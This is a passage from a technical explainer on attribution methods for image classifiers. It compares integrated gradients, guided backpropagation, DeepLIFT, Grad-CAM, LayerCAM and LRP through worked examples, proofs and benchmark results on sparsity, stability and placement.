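Integrated gradients needs a baseline image x′, often a black one. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the actual image, then multiplies by the difference between the two:

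R_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f_c/∂x_i (x′ + α·(x − x′)) dα

In practice a program replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced steps.

The scores add up to f_c(x) − f_c(x′), a property called completeness. At each point on the line, the gradients multiplied by the differences, summed over the inputs, give the rate at which f_c changes. Adding up these changes along the line gives the total change. Averaging the gradients also solves the saturation problem. For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) and a path from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the difference of 2 gives a score of 1.

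In the worked network without biases, both hidden units are active all the way from a zero baseline to (2, 1, 1). The gradient is constant, so the result is again (−2, 5, 1). With the bias of −0.5, h2 is inactive for the first half of the path and its derivatives count only half:

(1, 1, −1) + 0.5·2·(−1, 2, 1) = (0, 3, 0)

Multiplying by the inputs gives (0, 3, 0), which adds up to the output of 3. One small bias has reduced the attributions of x1 and x3 to zero, while gradient × input still gives them −2 and 1.

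Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct difference, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to check the total and add steps if it is off. This check is easy, but it can't detect a poor baseline, since completeness holds for every baseline.

The baseline can change the map completely. In the version without biases, suppose the zero baseline is replaced with a uniform grey one, (1, 1, 1), whose output is 5. Only x1 differs from this baseline, so the scores become (−1, 0, 0), and x2, which had the highest score, now scores 0. Both maps are correct, but the zero baseline explains why the output is 4 rather than 0, while the grey one explains why it is 4 rather than 5.

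Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has no visible content and gets a model score near zero, such as a black image or pure noise. But with a black baseline, black pixels always get an attribution of 0. Sarpong and Commey list as alternatives the average image, a blurred copy and an average over many training images. Other variants change the path instead of the baseline. For example, guided integrated gradients changes the inputs with the smallest derivatives first, to avoid regions where large gradients add noise.

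The case for integrated gradients rests largely on axioms, which are properties that any attribution method should arguably have. One axiom, called sensitivity, requires that if the image and baseline differ in only one input and the outputs differ, that input gets a non-zero score. Another, implementation invariance, requires equal scores for two networks that compute the same function. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that others later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. Their paper offers four new sets of axioms, each satisfied only by integrated gradients within a class of methods. These results strengthen the case for the formula, but the user must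 still choose the baseline.

### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Deconvolution comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), which used it to show the patterns that activate a channel. It runs the network's layers in reverse, from the channel back to the image. Simonyan and colleagues showed that this matches computing the gradient, except at the ReLUs. In *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues combined how the gradient and deconvolution handle ReLUs into guided backpropagation.

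Let z be the input to a ReLU in the forward pass and s the signal that reaches it in the backward pass. The methods differ in when they let s through:

| Method | Passes s on if |
|---|---|
| Gradient | z > 0 |
| Deconvolution | s > 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | z > 0 and s > 0 |

In the worked network both units are active and both signals are positive, so all three methods give (−1, 5, 1). They differ if the output weight of h2 changes from 2 to −0.5, which makes the output 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The gradient is then

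(1, 1, −1) − 0.5·(−1, 2, 1) = (1.5, 0, −1.5)

Guided backpropagation discards the signal of −0.5 at h2, which leaves (1, 1, −1) from h1. Input x2 now has a score of 1, although a small change to it has no effect on the output, because raising x2 increases both hidden units and their effects on the output cancel. The map shows what helped activate h1 and omits the evidence that passes through h2.

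Deconvolution gives the same (1, 1, −1) here, but it would do so for any input. Its ReLU rule ignores the forward pass, so in a network without max-pooling the map doesn't depend on the image. With max-pooling, the map depends only on which unit had the largest value in each patch. Springenberg and colleagues found that in their network, which had no pooling, deconvolution produced no recognisable structure for the higher layers, while guided backpropagation produced clear images.

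Both methods need one backward pass and leave the user few choices. Springenberg and colleagues state that neither computes a true gradient. The scores are also not contributions, and they have no fixed sum.

Discarding negative signals can make a map look sparse. *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), which uses a variant of guided backpropagation, reports many more zero-valued pixels than in the gradient. Smilkov and colleagues found guided backpropagation's maps the sharpest of the four methods they compared, but the weakest at separating two objects in one image. The maps change little when the network's weights are randomised, so their sharpness is poor evidence of what the network used.

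### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, also compares the image with a baseline, which they call a reference. Instead of following a path between the two, it runs the network once on each and records how much every unit differs. Write Δ for such a difference. Each connection gets a multiplier, which plays the role of a derivative but covers the whole difference:

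- In a linear layer the multiplier is the weight w_ij.
- At a ReLU, the Rescale rule sets the multiplier to Δh/Δz, the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input.

A backward pass combines the multipliers using the chain rule, as for derivatives. Each input's score is its combined multiplier times Δx_i, and the scores add up to f_c(x) − f_c(x′). Biases are the same in both runs, so they cancel and get no score.

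With a zero reference and no biases, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives both ReLUs in the example a multiplier of 1, and the scores are (−2, 5, 1). With the bias of −0.5, the input to h2 goes from −0.5 to 0.5 while its output goes from 0 to 0.5, so its multiplier is 0.5. The scores are then (0, 3, 0), the same as for integrated gradients. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule as equivalent to gradient × input, but this example shows that the equivalence fails once there are biases.

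DeepLIFT also avoids sudden jumps in attribution. A single ReLU with a bias of −10 outputs 0 at x = 9.9 and 0.1 at x = 10.1. Between these points, gradient × input jumps from 0 to 10.1, while DeepLIFT with a zero reference rises from 0 to 0.1, as the output does.

If a network has one hidden layer and a linear output, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule matches integrated gradients for every baseline. The input to each hidden unit changes at a constant rate along the path, so the unit's average slope is Δh/Δz. In deeper networks, the inputs to later units no longer change at a constant rate, and the two methods can disagree. According to Sarpong and Commey, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) showed that the two methods still agree in the limit of small differences from the baseline, for networks built from simple layers.

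Sundararajan and colleagues give an example of such a disagreement, with two networks:

f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

Both networks compute the same function, and for the input (3, 1) both output 1. From a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks. DeepLIFT gives (1.5, −0.5) for f but (2, −1) for g, and LRP's scores also differ between the two. This example contradicts Sarpong and Commey, who mark DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule, and LRP with its standard rules, as implementation-invariant. A user who wants to know how a particular network reached its output may still accept scores that depend on its internal structure.

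Another disagreement concerns min(x1, x2), the smaller of two inputs. For the input (1, 3) and a zero baseline, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule give x1 the whole output of 1. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading because the minimum depends on both inputs. Their alternative, the RevealCancel rule, treats positive and negative changes separately and gives each input 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues find it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. Lowering x1 slightly would change the output, while lowering x2 slightly would not, which favours giving x1 the whole output. But raising x1 from 0 increases the output only because x2 is also above 0, which favours an equal split.

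*Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) describes the reference as the only crucial setting apart from the rule. Shrikumar and colleagues used an all-zero reference for handwritten digits, where zero is the background. For DNA sequences, they sometimes averaged the scores over several references made by shuffling the original sequence, which requires a backward pass for each reference.

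### Grad-CAM and its finer-grained successors

Grad-CAM stops at a convolutional layer instead of going back to the pixels. Let A^k_ij be the activation of channel k at position (i, j), and Z the number of positions. Each channel gets one weight, which is its average gradient:

a_k = (1/Z) · Σ_ij ∂f_c/∂A^k_ij

The map is the weighted sum of the channels, with negative values set to 0:

L_ij = ReLU(Σ_k a_k · A^k_ij)

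The program then stretches this map to the size of the image. If h1 and h2 in the worked network were channels with one position each, the map would be a single number, 1·2 + 2·1 = 4, which would apply to the whole input and not be divided among x1, x2 and x3.

Grad-CAM's single weight per channel prevents it from getting more detail out of an earlier layer, even though that layer has a finer grid. Suppose a channel responds to fur and has an activation of 3 both on a cat and on a rug. On a grid of four positions, the gradient is 0.4 at the cat and 0 everywhere else. The channel's weight is the average gradient, 0.4/4 = 0.1, so Grad-CAM gives the cat and the rug the same score of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. This problem is more common in early layers, whose channels respond to simple patterns that occur in many objects. Users therefore usually choose the last convolutional layer, which *Towards Better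 Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) describes as the expected best compromise between meaning and spatial detail.

LayerCAM replaces the channel's weight with a separate weight for each position, which is the gradient there if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In the example, the cat gets 0.4·3 = 1.2 and the rug gets 0. HiResCAM also multiplies each activation by its own gradient but keeps the negative gradients, so it is equivalent to gradient × input at a convolutional layer.

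Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023), in *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, measured how much worse the maps get when they are computed from earlier layers. For each map, they blurred the half of the image's pixels with the lowest scores and recorded the average percentage fall in the class probability (smaller is better). Moving from a 14 × 14 grid to a 56 × 56 grid increased this fall from 45% to 84% for Grad-CAM, but only from 24% to 31% for LayerCAM. LayerCAM's maps also became noisier, which Qiu et al. attribute to gradient shattering.

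FG-CAM computes the weighted channels at the last convolutional layer, as Grad-CAM does, then passes these values down to the pixels with LRP's z+ rule and, at the image, the bounded-pixel rule. Guided Grad-CAM adds detail in another way, by stretching Grad-CAM's map to the size of the image and multiplying it by a guided backpropagation map. Shrikumar and colleagues object that it inherits the problems guided backpropagation has from discarding negative signals.

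Grad-CAM's maps have low resolution, but the method has practical advantages. It needs no baseline or propagation rules, and its backward pass covers only the layers above the chosen one, so less gradient noise builds up. Its maps also tend to differ between classes, whereas Qiu and colleagues describe LRP maps made with the z+ and bounded-pixel rules as not class-discriminative. A coarse region may be enough to show whether a network used the cat or the dog, but it can't show whether the network used the cat's ears or its whiskers if both fall within the same few cells.

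### The methods compared

In the table, "difference" means the class score for the image minus the class score for the baseline. Each number of backward passes is for one class and one baseline.

| Method | What it measures | Sum of the scores | Resolution | Backward passes | Main choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Sensitivity | Not fixed | Pixels | 1 | How to pool colours |
| Gradient × input | Contribution, by linear estimate | Class score, in ReLU networks without biases | Pixels | 1 | Value coded as 0 |
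| SmoothGrad | Average sensitivity near the image | Not fixed | Pixels | About 50 | Noise level, number of samples |
| Integrated gradients | Contribution relative to a baseline | Difference | Pixels | Usually 20–300 | Baseline, number of steps |
| Deconvolution | Patterns that excite a unit | Not fixed | Pixels | 1 | Unit to visualise |
| Guided backpropagation | Patterns that excite a unit, without negative signals | Not fixed | Pixels | 1 | Unit to visualise |
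| DeepLIFT | Contribution relative to a baseline | Difference | Pixels | 1 | Baseline, Rescale or RevealCancel |
| Grad-CAM | Regional evidence for a class | Not fixed in general | Grid of the chosen layer | 1, partial | Layer |
| LayerCAM | Regional evidence for a class | Not fixed | Grid of the chosen layer | 1, partial | Layer |
| LRP | Contribution, as defined by the rules | Class score, minus what biases and ε absorb | Pixels | 1 | Rule for each layer, values of ε, γ, α and β |

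## When does LRP differ from gradient times input?

In the three-input network, LRP's basic rule and gradient × input both gave (−2, 5, 1). The two methods agree on every input to a ReLU network of any depth. LRP can differ from gradient × input only if it uses another rule or the network contains something other than ReLUs, linear layers and max-pooling.

### Proof of the equality

Let c_j be the derivative of the class score with respect to a_j, the activation of unit j. The claim is that the relevance R_j equals a_j·c_j for every unit in every layer. For the pixels, this product is gradient × input.

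The claim holds at the output, where the relevance is the score itself and the derivative of the score with respect to itself is 1. Now suppose that it holds for one layer. The basic rule then gives unit i in the layer below

R_i = Σ_j (a_i·w_ij / z_j) · a_j·c_j

An active ReLU has a_j = z_j, so these two terms cancel. An inactive one has a_j = 0 and passes on nothing. This leaves

R_i = a_i · Σ_j w_ij·c_j, summed over the active units

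By the chain rule, this sum is the derivative of the class score with respect to a_i, so R_i = a_i·c_i. The same step applies at each layer down to the pixels. At a max-pooling layer, both methods send everything to the unit with the largest value.

The cancellation requires z_j to include the bias. With a bias of −0.5, h2 has an activation of 0.5 and a relevance of 1. Dividing its contributions −2, 2 and 1 by 0.5 gives −4, 4 and 2, as it did without the bias, so the map is still (−2, 5, 1), the same as gradient × input. Biases do break conservation, because they receive some of the relevance, in this case −1.

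Leaving biases out of the denominator conserves relevance from layer to layer, as *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* (2021) notes. In the example, h2 then passes on −2, 2 and 1, and the map becomes (0, 3, 0), which adds up to 3 but no longer equals gradient × input. This variant can also reverse signs. Suppose a unit has contributions of 1 and −2 and a bias of 3, so its activation is 2. Without the bias, the denominator is −1, and a relevance of 2 splits into −2 for the input that raised the activation and +4 for the one that lowered it.

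Shrikumar and colleagues proved the equality in 2016 for the case where the denominator includes the biases and ε approaches 0. Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) gave a layer-by-layer proof in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*, treating each bias as the weight of an extra input fixed at 1. In 2017, Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues extended the result to other activation functions in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*.

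In their 2017 paper on DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues describe LRP and gradient times input as equivalent "within a scaling factor". The factor is 1 if relevance starts at the class score. Some programs start relevance at 1 instead, which divides the map by the score but doesn't change its pattern.

### Consequences for sparsity and exactness

With the basic rule, LRP gives the same map of a ReLU network as gradient × input, so it is no sparser or more exact and has the same Gini index, localisation and faithfulness. Gradient × input is also easier to compute, because it involves no division and needs no ε to keep the denominators away from zero.

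A very small ε changes little unless the activations are small too. With ε = 0.001, a unit with an activation of 1 loses 0.1% of its relevance, and ten such layers in a row lose about 1%.

An experiment supports the warning by Smilkov and colleagues that a map's sharpness may come partly from the image. Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on handwritten digits, added increasing amounts of noise to the images, and judged the maps by eye. Without noise, the basic rule gave a very crisp map, partly because the black background pixels were coded as 0. As the noise increased, this map got worse, while the plain gradient, whose background was noisier to begin with, stayed fairly stable.

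### LRP as a modified gradient

Other LRP rules also produce scores of the form R_i = a_i·c_i, but c_i is no longer the derivative. It comes from a modified chain rule:

c_i = Σ_j v_ij · g_j · c_j

Here v_ij replaces the weight and g_j replaces the derivative of the activation function. With ReLUs and no biases, the replacements are as follows:

| Rule | v_ij | g_j for an active unit |
|---|---|---|
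| Basic (true gradient) | w_ij | 1 |
| ε | w_ij | z_j / (z_j + ε) |
| γ | w_ij + γ·w_ij+ | z_j / Σ_i a_i·(w_ij + γ·w_ij+) |
| z+ | w_ij+ | z_j / Σ_i a_i·w_ij+ |

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) derives the version for γ and describes it as a smoothed gradient with a bias towards positive values, like that of deconvolution and guided backpropagation.

The ε rule keeps the weights but lowers g_j most for weakly active units. When ε is much larger than most activations, only the strongest factors remain, and Nielsen and colleagues say this is why the maps are sparser and less noisy. The γ and z+ rules also change the weights, so they can change the sign of a score.

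### Other activation functions

LRP passes relevance through an activation function f unchanged, whatever its shape. Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP's basic rule amounts to using f(z)/z in place of the derivative f′(z). The two are equal for a ReLU and for a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of replacing them with 0.

Shrikumar and colleagues state the condition as piecewise linear activations. This is slightly too broad, because each piece must also lie on a line through the origin. For example, a ReLU capped at 6 is piecewise linear, but at z = 8 its derivative is 0 while f(z)/z is 0.75.

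For tanh, an S-shaped function through the origin, f(z)/z is the average slope between 0 and z. At z = 2 this is 0.48, while the derivative is 0.07. LRP therefore gives units that have levelled off more weight than gradient × input does, which can be an advantage because it reduces the saturation problem. In a tanh network without biases, the basic rule matches DeepLIFT with a zero baseline.

The sigmoid function causes more trouble because its value at z = 0 is 0.5. Its derivative there is 0.25, but f(z)/z is about 50 at z = 0.01 and about −50 at z = −0.01. Softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, is also above 0 at z = 0. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP with the ε rule did not give meaningful maps for digit classifiers with sigmoid or softplus units. The scores concentrated on a few pixels, probably because of these large factors. Such a map would do well on a sparsity measure for a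 purely numerical reason.

GELU, another smooth relative of the ReLU, passes through the origin, so the factor f(z)/z stays bounded. The two methods still differ and can even give results with opposite signs. At z = −1, f(z)/z is 0.16 and the derivative is −0.08.

LRP and gradient × input also differ when the network uses multiplication. If a gate g multiplies a signal s, gradient × input assigns the full product g·s to each, counting it twice. LRP's usual rule assigns all of it to the signal.

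### Gradient shattering

The basic rule reproduces gradient × input, so it also reproduces the gradient's noise. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied this noise in untrained networks with random weights, a single number as input and output, and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative changed like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

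The explanation is that a gradient is a sum over paths through the network. Each path contributes the product of its weights, provided that every unit on it is active. For two typical inputs, Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half of the units in a layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both. Half of the units that are active for one input are then also active for the other, so the proportion of shared paths halves with every layer. The weights of different paths are uncorrelated, which gives

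correlation between the two gradients = 1/2^L

for L layers. This is about 0.001 for 10 layers and 0.00000006 for 24.

Two nearly identical images share more active units than this. If 95% of the units active for one are also active for the other, the same argument gives a correlation of 0.95^L, which is 0.60 for 10 layers and 0.29 for 24. The gradients of similar images can therefore still differ considerably in a deep network.

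Skip connections slow the loss of correlation. In networks that also use batch normalisation, the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L, where L is the number of layers, rather than exponentially. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.1, or 0.7 if the network multiplies each layer's output by 0.1 before adding it to the skip connection. They also tested convolutional networks on small photographs. As depth increased from 2 to 50 layers, the gradients of different images lost their common structure in plain networks but kept much of it in networks with skip connections.

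These results are for untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. Evidence from trained networks is less systematic. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* tests VGG-16 on consecutive frames of a video of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" score changes much faster from frame to frame than the score does. This shows that training does not remove the problem, but one video can't show how common it is.

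Balduzzi and colleagues compared gradients between inputs, whereas the speckle in a map consists of differences between neighbouring pixels of one image. The two are related because a convolutional network applies the same filters at every position. Neighbouring pixels have almost the same surroundings, shifted by one pixel, so they would get similar scores if the gradient varied smoothly. In a deep network, however, this small shift can activate different units, and the derivatives may then differ in size and even in sign. Multiplying by the pixel values doesn't remove these differences, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values.

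### How the rules reduce the noise

The table shows how the rules change the total positive and negative relevance that a single unit passes on. Suppose the unit's positive contributions add up to 10 and its negative ones to −9, so its activation is 1. Let c_j = 1, so that its relevance equals its activation. A slight change to the image then strengthens the negative contributions to −9.9 and then to −10.1, which switches the unit off.

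| Rule | Negative total −9 | Negative total −9.9 | Negative total −10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | +10, −9 | +10, −9.9 | 0, 0 |
| ε = 1 | +5, −4.5 | +0.91, −0.90 | 0, 0 |
| γ = 1 | +1.82, −0.82 | +0.20, −0.10 | 0, 0 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | +2, −1 | +0.2, −0.1 | 0, 0 |
| z+ | +1, 0 | +0.1, 0 | 0, 0 |

Under the basic rule, 10 and −9.9 nearly cancel in the denominator, leaving 0.1. Dividing by 0.1 turns the unit's relevance of 0.1 back into two amounts of about 10 with opposite signs. The unit passes these on until it switches off, when they drop to zero. Many such jumps, in many layers, produce a shattered gradient.

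With γ = 1, the denominator is 20 − 9.9 = 10.1, so it stays large even when the activation approaches 0. The relevance the unit passes on then shrinks smoothly to 0 with its activation. The z+ rule goes further and leaves the negative contributions out of the denominator. The ε rule also removes the jump, but it keeps the ratio of positive to negative relevance unchanged.

These rules also limit how much noise can build up over several layers. For an active unit without a bias, the negative contributions can't outweigh the positive ones, so the unit passes on a total absolute relevance of at most (2 + γ)/γ times what it received. That is 9 times for γ = 0.25 and 3 times for γ = 1. The limit is 1 + 2β for the αβ rule and 1 for z+, while the basic rule has none. Over ten layers, a factor of 3 per layer could reach 59,049, although amounts from different units partly cancel in practice. This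 may explain why α = 2 with β = 1 worked well on CaffeNet but α = 1 with β = 0 was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet, as reported in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*.

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, prove bounds for whole networks that don't depend on the size of the weights under the αβ rule, whereas the bound for the gradient grows with the weights. For the γ rule they need an extra condition, because a positive bias can keep a unit active when its negative contributions outweigh the positive ones. For example, contributions of 1 and −2 with a bias of 3 give an activation of 2. Setting γ = 1 doubles the positive contribution, so if the denominator leaves out the bias, it is 2 − 2 = 0. A γ that is too small can therefore bring back the instability it was meant to prevent.

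Binder and colleagues also measured stability on 1,000 photographs with three trained networks. For each photograph, they averaged the maps of 25, 50 or 100 copies with random noise or altered colours, then measured the distance between this average and one from a separate set of copies. They first scaled the averages to the same length, because the raw values of LRP and the gradient differ greatly in size. A smaller distance means a more stable map. On EfficientNet with 25 noisy copies, the median distance for gradient × input was 6.5 times that for LRP with α = 1, β = 0 and 2.6 times that for LRP with α = 2, β = 1.

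Part of the advantage of α1β0 may come from its lack of negative scores, because two maps with only positive scores can't point in opposite directions. The squared gradient also has no negative scores, so it is a fairer comparison. On ResNet-50 its distance was 2.1 to 3.1 times that for α1β0, but only 0.9 to 1.3 times that for α = 2, β = 1. The z+ rule (α1β0) therefore seems to stabilise the maps, while the benefit of α = 2, β = 1 depends on the network and the comparison.

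A stable map can still be wrong, but some evidence suggests that smoothing also improves accuracy. *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* reports that a larger γ, especially in the lower layers, brings LRP scores closer to Shapley values. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is added, over all possible orders of adding the features. This makes it a reasonable standard for measuring contribution, though the value depends on how absent features are replaced.

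### The cost of less noise

The rules reduce noise partly by giving less weight to negative evidence. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* compared a composite LRP with integrated gradients on photographs and found fewer negative scores in the LRP maps. If every layer uses the z+ rule, a positive class score produces no negative scores in the map, but the map may also lose information about the class.

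With LRP-γ, the sign of an input's score can depend on the value of γ that the user chooses. In the three-input network, the score of x1 changes from negative to positive at γ ≈ 0.43, even though the network stays the same.

The maps also become worse guides to what a small change to the image would do. Dividing the scores by the input values (2, 1, 1) gives the slopes that each map implies:

- The basic rule gives the true gradient, (−1, 5, 1).
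- With γ = 1, the slopes are (0.3, 2.8, 0.6).
- With z+, they are (0.67, 2, 0.67).

Raising x1 by 0.01 lowers the output by 0.01, but both modified rules imply that it would rise. The slopes from γ or z+, unlike SmoothGrad's average of signed gradients, are generally not the gradient of any function, so it is harder to say what they measure.

Dropping negative scores matters more if those scores were reliable. When Ancona and colleagues removed pixels with negative scores from a handwritten digit, the class score rose, which showed that images do contain real negative evidence. But on Inception V3, a much deeper network for photographs, all the gradient-based methods they tested were poor at predicting whether a pixel counted for or against the class. Dropping negative evidence therefore probably loses more useful information in small networks, where the signs are often right, than in deep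 ones, where many of them are noise.

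## Are LRP maps sparser and better placed than the others?

A rule that reduces noise does not necessarily make the map sparser. In the three-input network, the z+ rule reduces noise the most but gives a Gini index of only 0.22, compared with 0.33 for the basic rule, 0.37 for γ = 1 and 0.42 for ε = 1. The plain gradient, (−1, 5, 1), has an index of 0.38, which is within the range of these LRP rules. A method's settings can matter more than the choice of method. Integrated gradients has an index of 0.33 with a zero baseline, but 0.67, the highest possible value, with the grey baseline, where only x1 has a score.

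### Comparisons of sparsity on real images

An early comparison, *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015), measured the complexity of maps by their file size, because noisy maps are harder to compress. It compared three methods (LRP under the αβ rule, the plain gradient and deconvolution) on 5,040 images from each of three photo collections. LRP used α = 2 and β = −1 in the paper's notation, where α + β = 1. This is equivalent to α = 2 and β = 1 in the more common notation, where α − β = 1.

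| Average file size in kilobytes | Gradient | Deconvolution | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNG (keeps every detail) | 177–183 | 164–167 | 154–155 |
| JPEG (discards fine detail) | 22–25 | 18–20 | 13–14 |

The LRP files were the smallest for almost every image, though in PNG format they were only 6–7% smaller than those for deconvolution. File size is also a poor measure of sparsity. A map with the same score for every pixel would compress to almost nothing, yet its Gini index is 0, the value for the least sparse map. The paper's second measure, MATLAB's entropy function, has the same problem because it counts how often each brightness occurs. It gives an even map an entropy of 0, whereas entropy calculated from each pixel's share of the total score would be at its maximum. These results are therefore better evidence for LRP maps being less noisy than for their being sparser. The LRP maps also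 pooled the colour channels using sums, which let opposite scores cancel, while the other maps used norms, which don't.

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) compared 17 attribution methods. Their benchmark, LATEC, covers images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, which describe a shape by points on its surface. For images, they used three datasets and three networks. Three of their 20 metrics measure sparsity: the Gini index, entropy and the number of scores above a threshold. The table gives the average rank over these three metrics, where 1 is the sparsest.

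| Method | Images (of 17) | 3D scans (of 17) | Point clouds (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 1.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| DeepLIFT | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 3.0 | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Gradient × input | 4.3 | 5.3 | 2.0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 4.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 12.0 | 11.3 | – |
| Gradient | 12.3 | 14.3 | 8.0 |

This is the best evidence that LRP maps are sparser, because LRP ranked first on all three metrics for images. But ranks don't show how large the differences are, and on point clouds four of the other methods were sparser. The result is also specific to the rules Klein and colleagues used, which were ε and γ for convolutional networks and z+ for transformers, and they tuned the settings by eye.

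Klein and colleagues were surprised that Grad-CAM ranked so low, since its maps usually show one or two compact spots. They suspect it did so because all three metrics treat each pixel separately and ignore its position, and they therefore advise caution in interpreting the rankings. For example, if a map spreads its total evenly over k of n pixels, its Gini index is 1 − k/n. In an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a solid block of 5,000 pixels gets 0.90, while 2,500 pixels scattered over the whole image get 0.95, even though most people would find the block easier to read.

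LRP was the sparsest method, but it ranked between 11th and 16th of 17 methods on ten of the eleven faithfulness metrics for images. Klein and colleagues attribute this to its tendency to give scores to a very small set of pixels, which can leave out important ones. Expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines, had the least sparse image maps but was among the best methods for faithfulness and for stability under small changes. Adding SmoothGrad to a method made its maps noticeably sparser but not substantially more faithful, so users who only want sparse maps have options other than LRP.

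Some measures of sparsity are also easy to game. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) points out that a map of all zeros gets the best possible score on a measure of how much of the map is active. The paper also constructs naive maps that score well on both this measure and a faithfulness measure.

### Pruned LRP

If ordinary LRP maps were already as sparse as users need, nobody would have to make them sparser. Yanez Sarmiento, Witzke and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Explanations of Neural Networks Using Pruned Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, object that current explanation methods leave it to the reader to separate relevant scores from noise. People can often do this with a photograph because they recognise the object, but not with a DNA sequence. Pruned LRP therefore removes small relevance scores during the backward pass:

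1. Use ordinary LRP to compute the relevance of the units in the next layer down.
2. Separate the positive scores from the negative ones and sort each group by size.
3. In each group, set the smallest scores to 0, as long as they add up to no more than a chosen proportion p of the group's total.
4. Share out the removed relevance among the remaining units, so that the total stays the same.
5. Repeat this for each layer, but leave the pixel scores unpruned, because pruning those would only apply a threshold to the finished map.

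There are two ways to do step 4. PLRP-λ multiplies the remaining scores in each group by a constant. PLRP-M sets the activations of the pruned units to 0 and applies the LRP rule again. Suppose a unit has a relevance of 0.5 and its inputs contribute 4, 1 and −4.5, which add up to 0.5. The basic rule passes on 4, 1 and −4.5. With p = 0.2, pruning removes the score of 1, which is 20% of the positive total of 5. The two versions then give different results:

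- PLRP-λ multiplies the remaining positive score by 5/4, which gives 5 and −4.5.
- PLRP-M has contributions of 4 and −4.5 left, which add up to −0.5. Multiplying them by 0.5/(−0.5) gives −4 and 4.5.

Both results still add up to 0.5, but PLRP-M has reversed both signs. Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues think such reversals are one reason PLRP-λ did better in their tests.

The user can fix p in advance or let the program choose it for each layer. To choose p, the program divides the increase in sparsity by the proportion of relevance removed. This ratio falls as the program removes larger scores, and pruning stops when the ratio drops below a set minimum. The suggested minimum is 1.

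They tested the method on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with values of p from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, using photographs with pixel-level masks of the main object. The Gini index and relevance mass accuracy, the share of the relevance that falls inside the mask, both increased sharply, with most of the improvement at values of p below 0.2. At higher values, mass accuracy fell again because pruning also removed relevance from the object. Most versions were slightly less faithful than ordinary LRP, mainly in how they ranked the less important pixels.

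The DNA test used two small convolutional networks and artificial 250-letter sequences, each containing known patterns that determined the right answer. Pruning again increased both the Gini index and the share of relevance on the patterns. In one example, pruning kept weak scores inside a pattern while removing stronger noise elsewhere. A threshold on the finished map could not do this, because it would remove the weaker scores first.

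These experiments compare pruned LRP only with ordinary LRP, so they don't show that either is sparser than integrated gradients or DeepLIFT. They do show that ordinary LRP maps contain a good deal of noise that pruning can remove. Yanez Sarmiento and colleagues add that other attribution methods could use pruning too, so any advantage it gives LRP may not last.

### Placement when the right object is known

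The benchmark by Arras and colleagues provides the strongest evidence on placement, because each simple question concerns one object on an uninformative grey surface. It has 39,761 such questions about 10,000 images, and the network answers 98.2% of them correctly. The table gives the average relevance mass accuracy ("mass") and relevance rank accuracy ("rank") for the correctly answered questions. Rank accuracy depends only on the highest-scoring pixels.

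| Method | Mass on target | Rank on target | Mass, large targets | Mass on any object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, α1β0 with bounded-pixel rule | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| LRP, α1β0 in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
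| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
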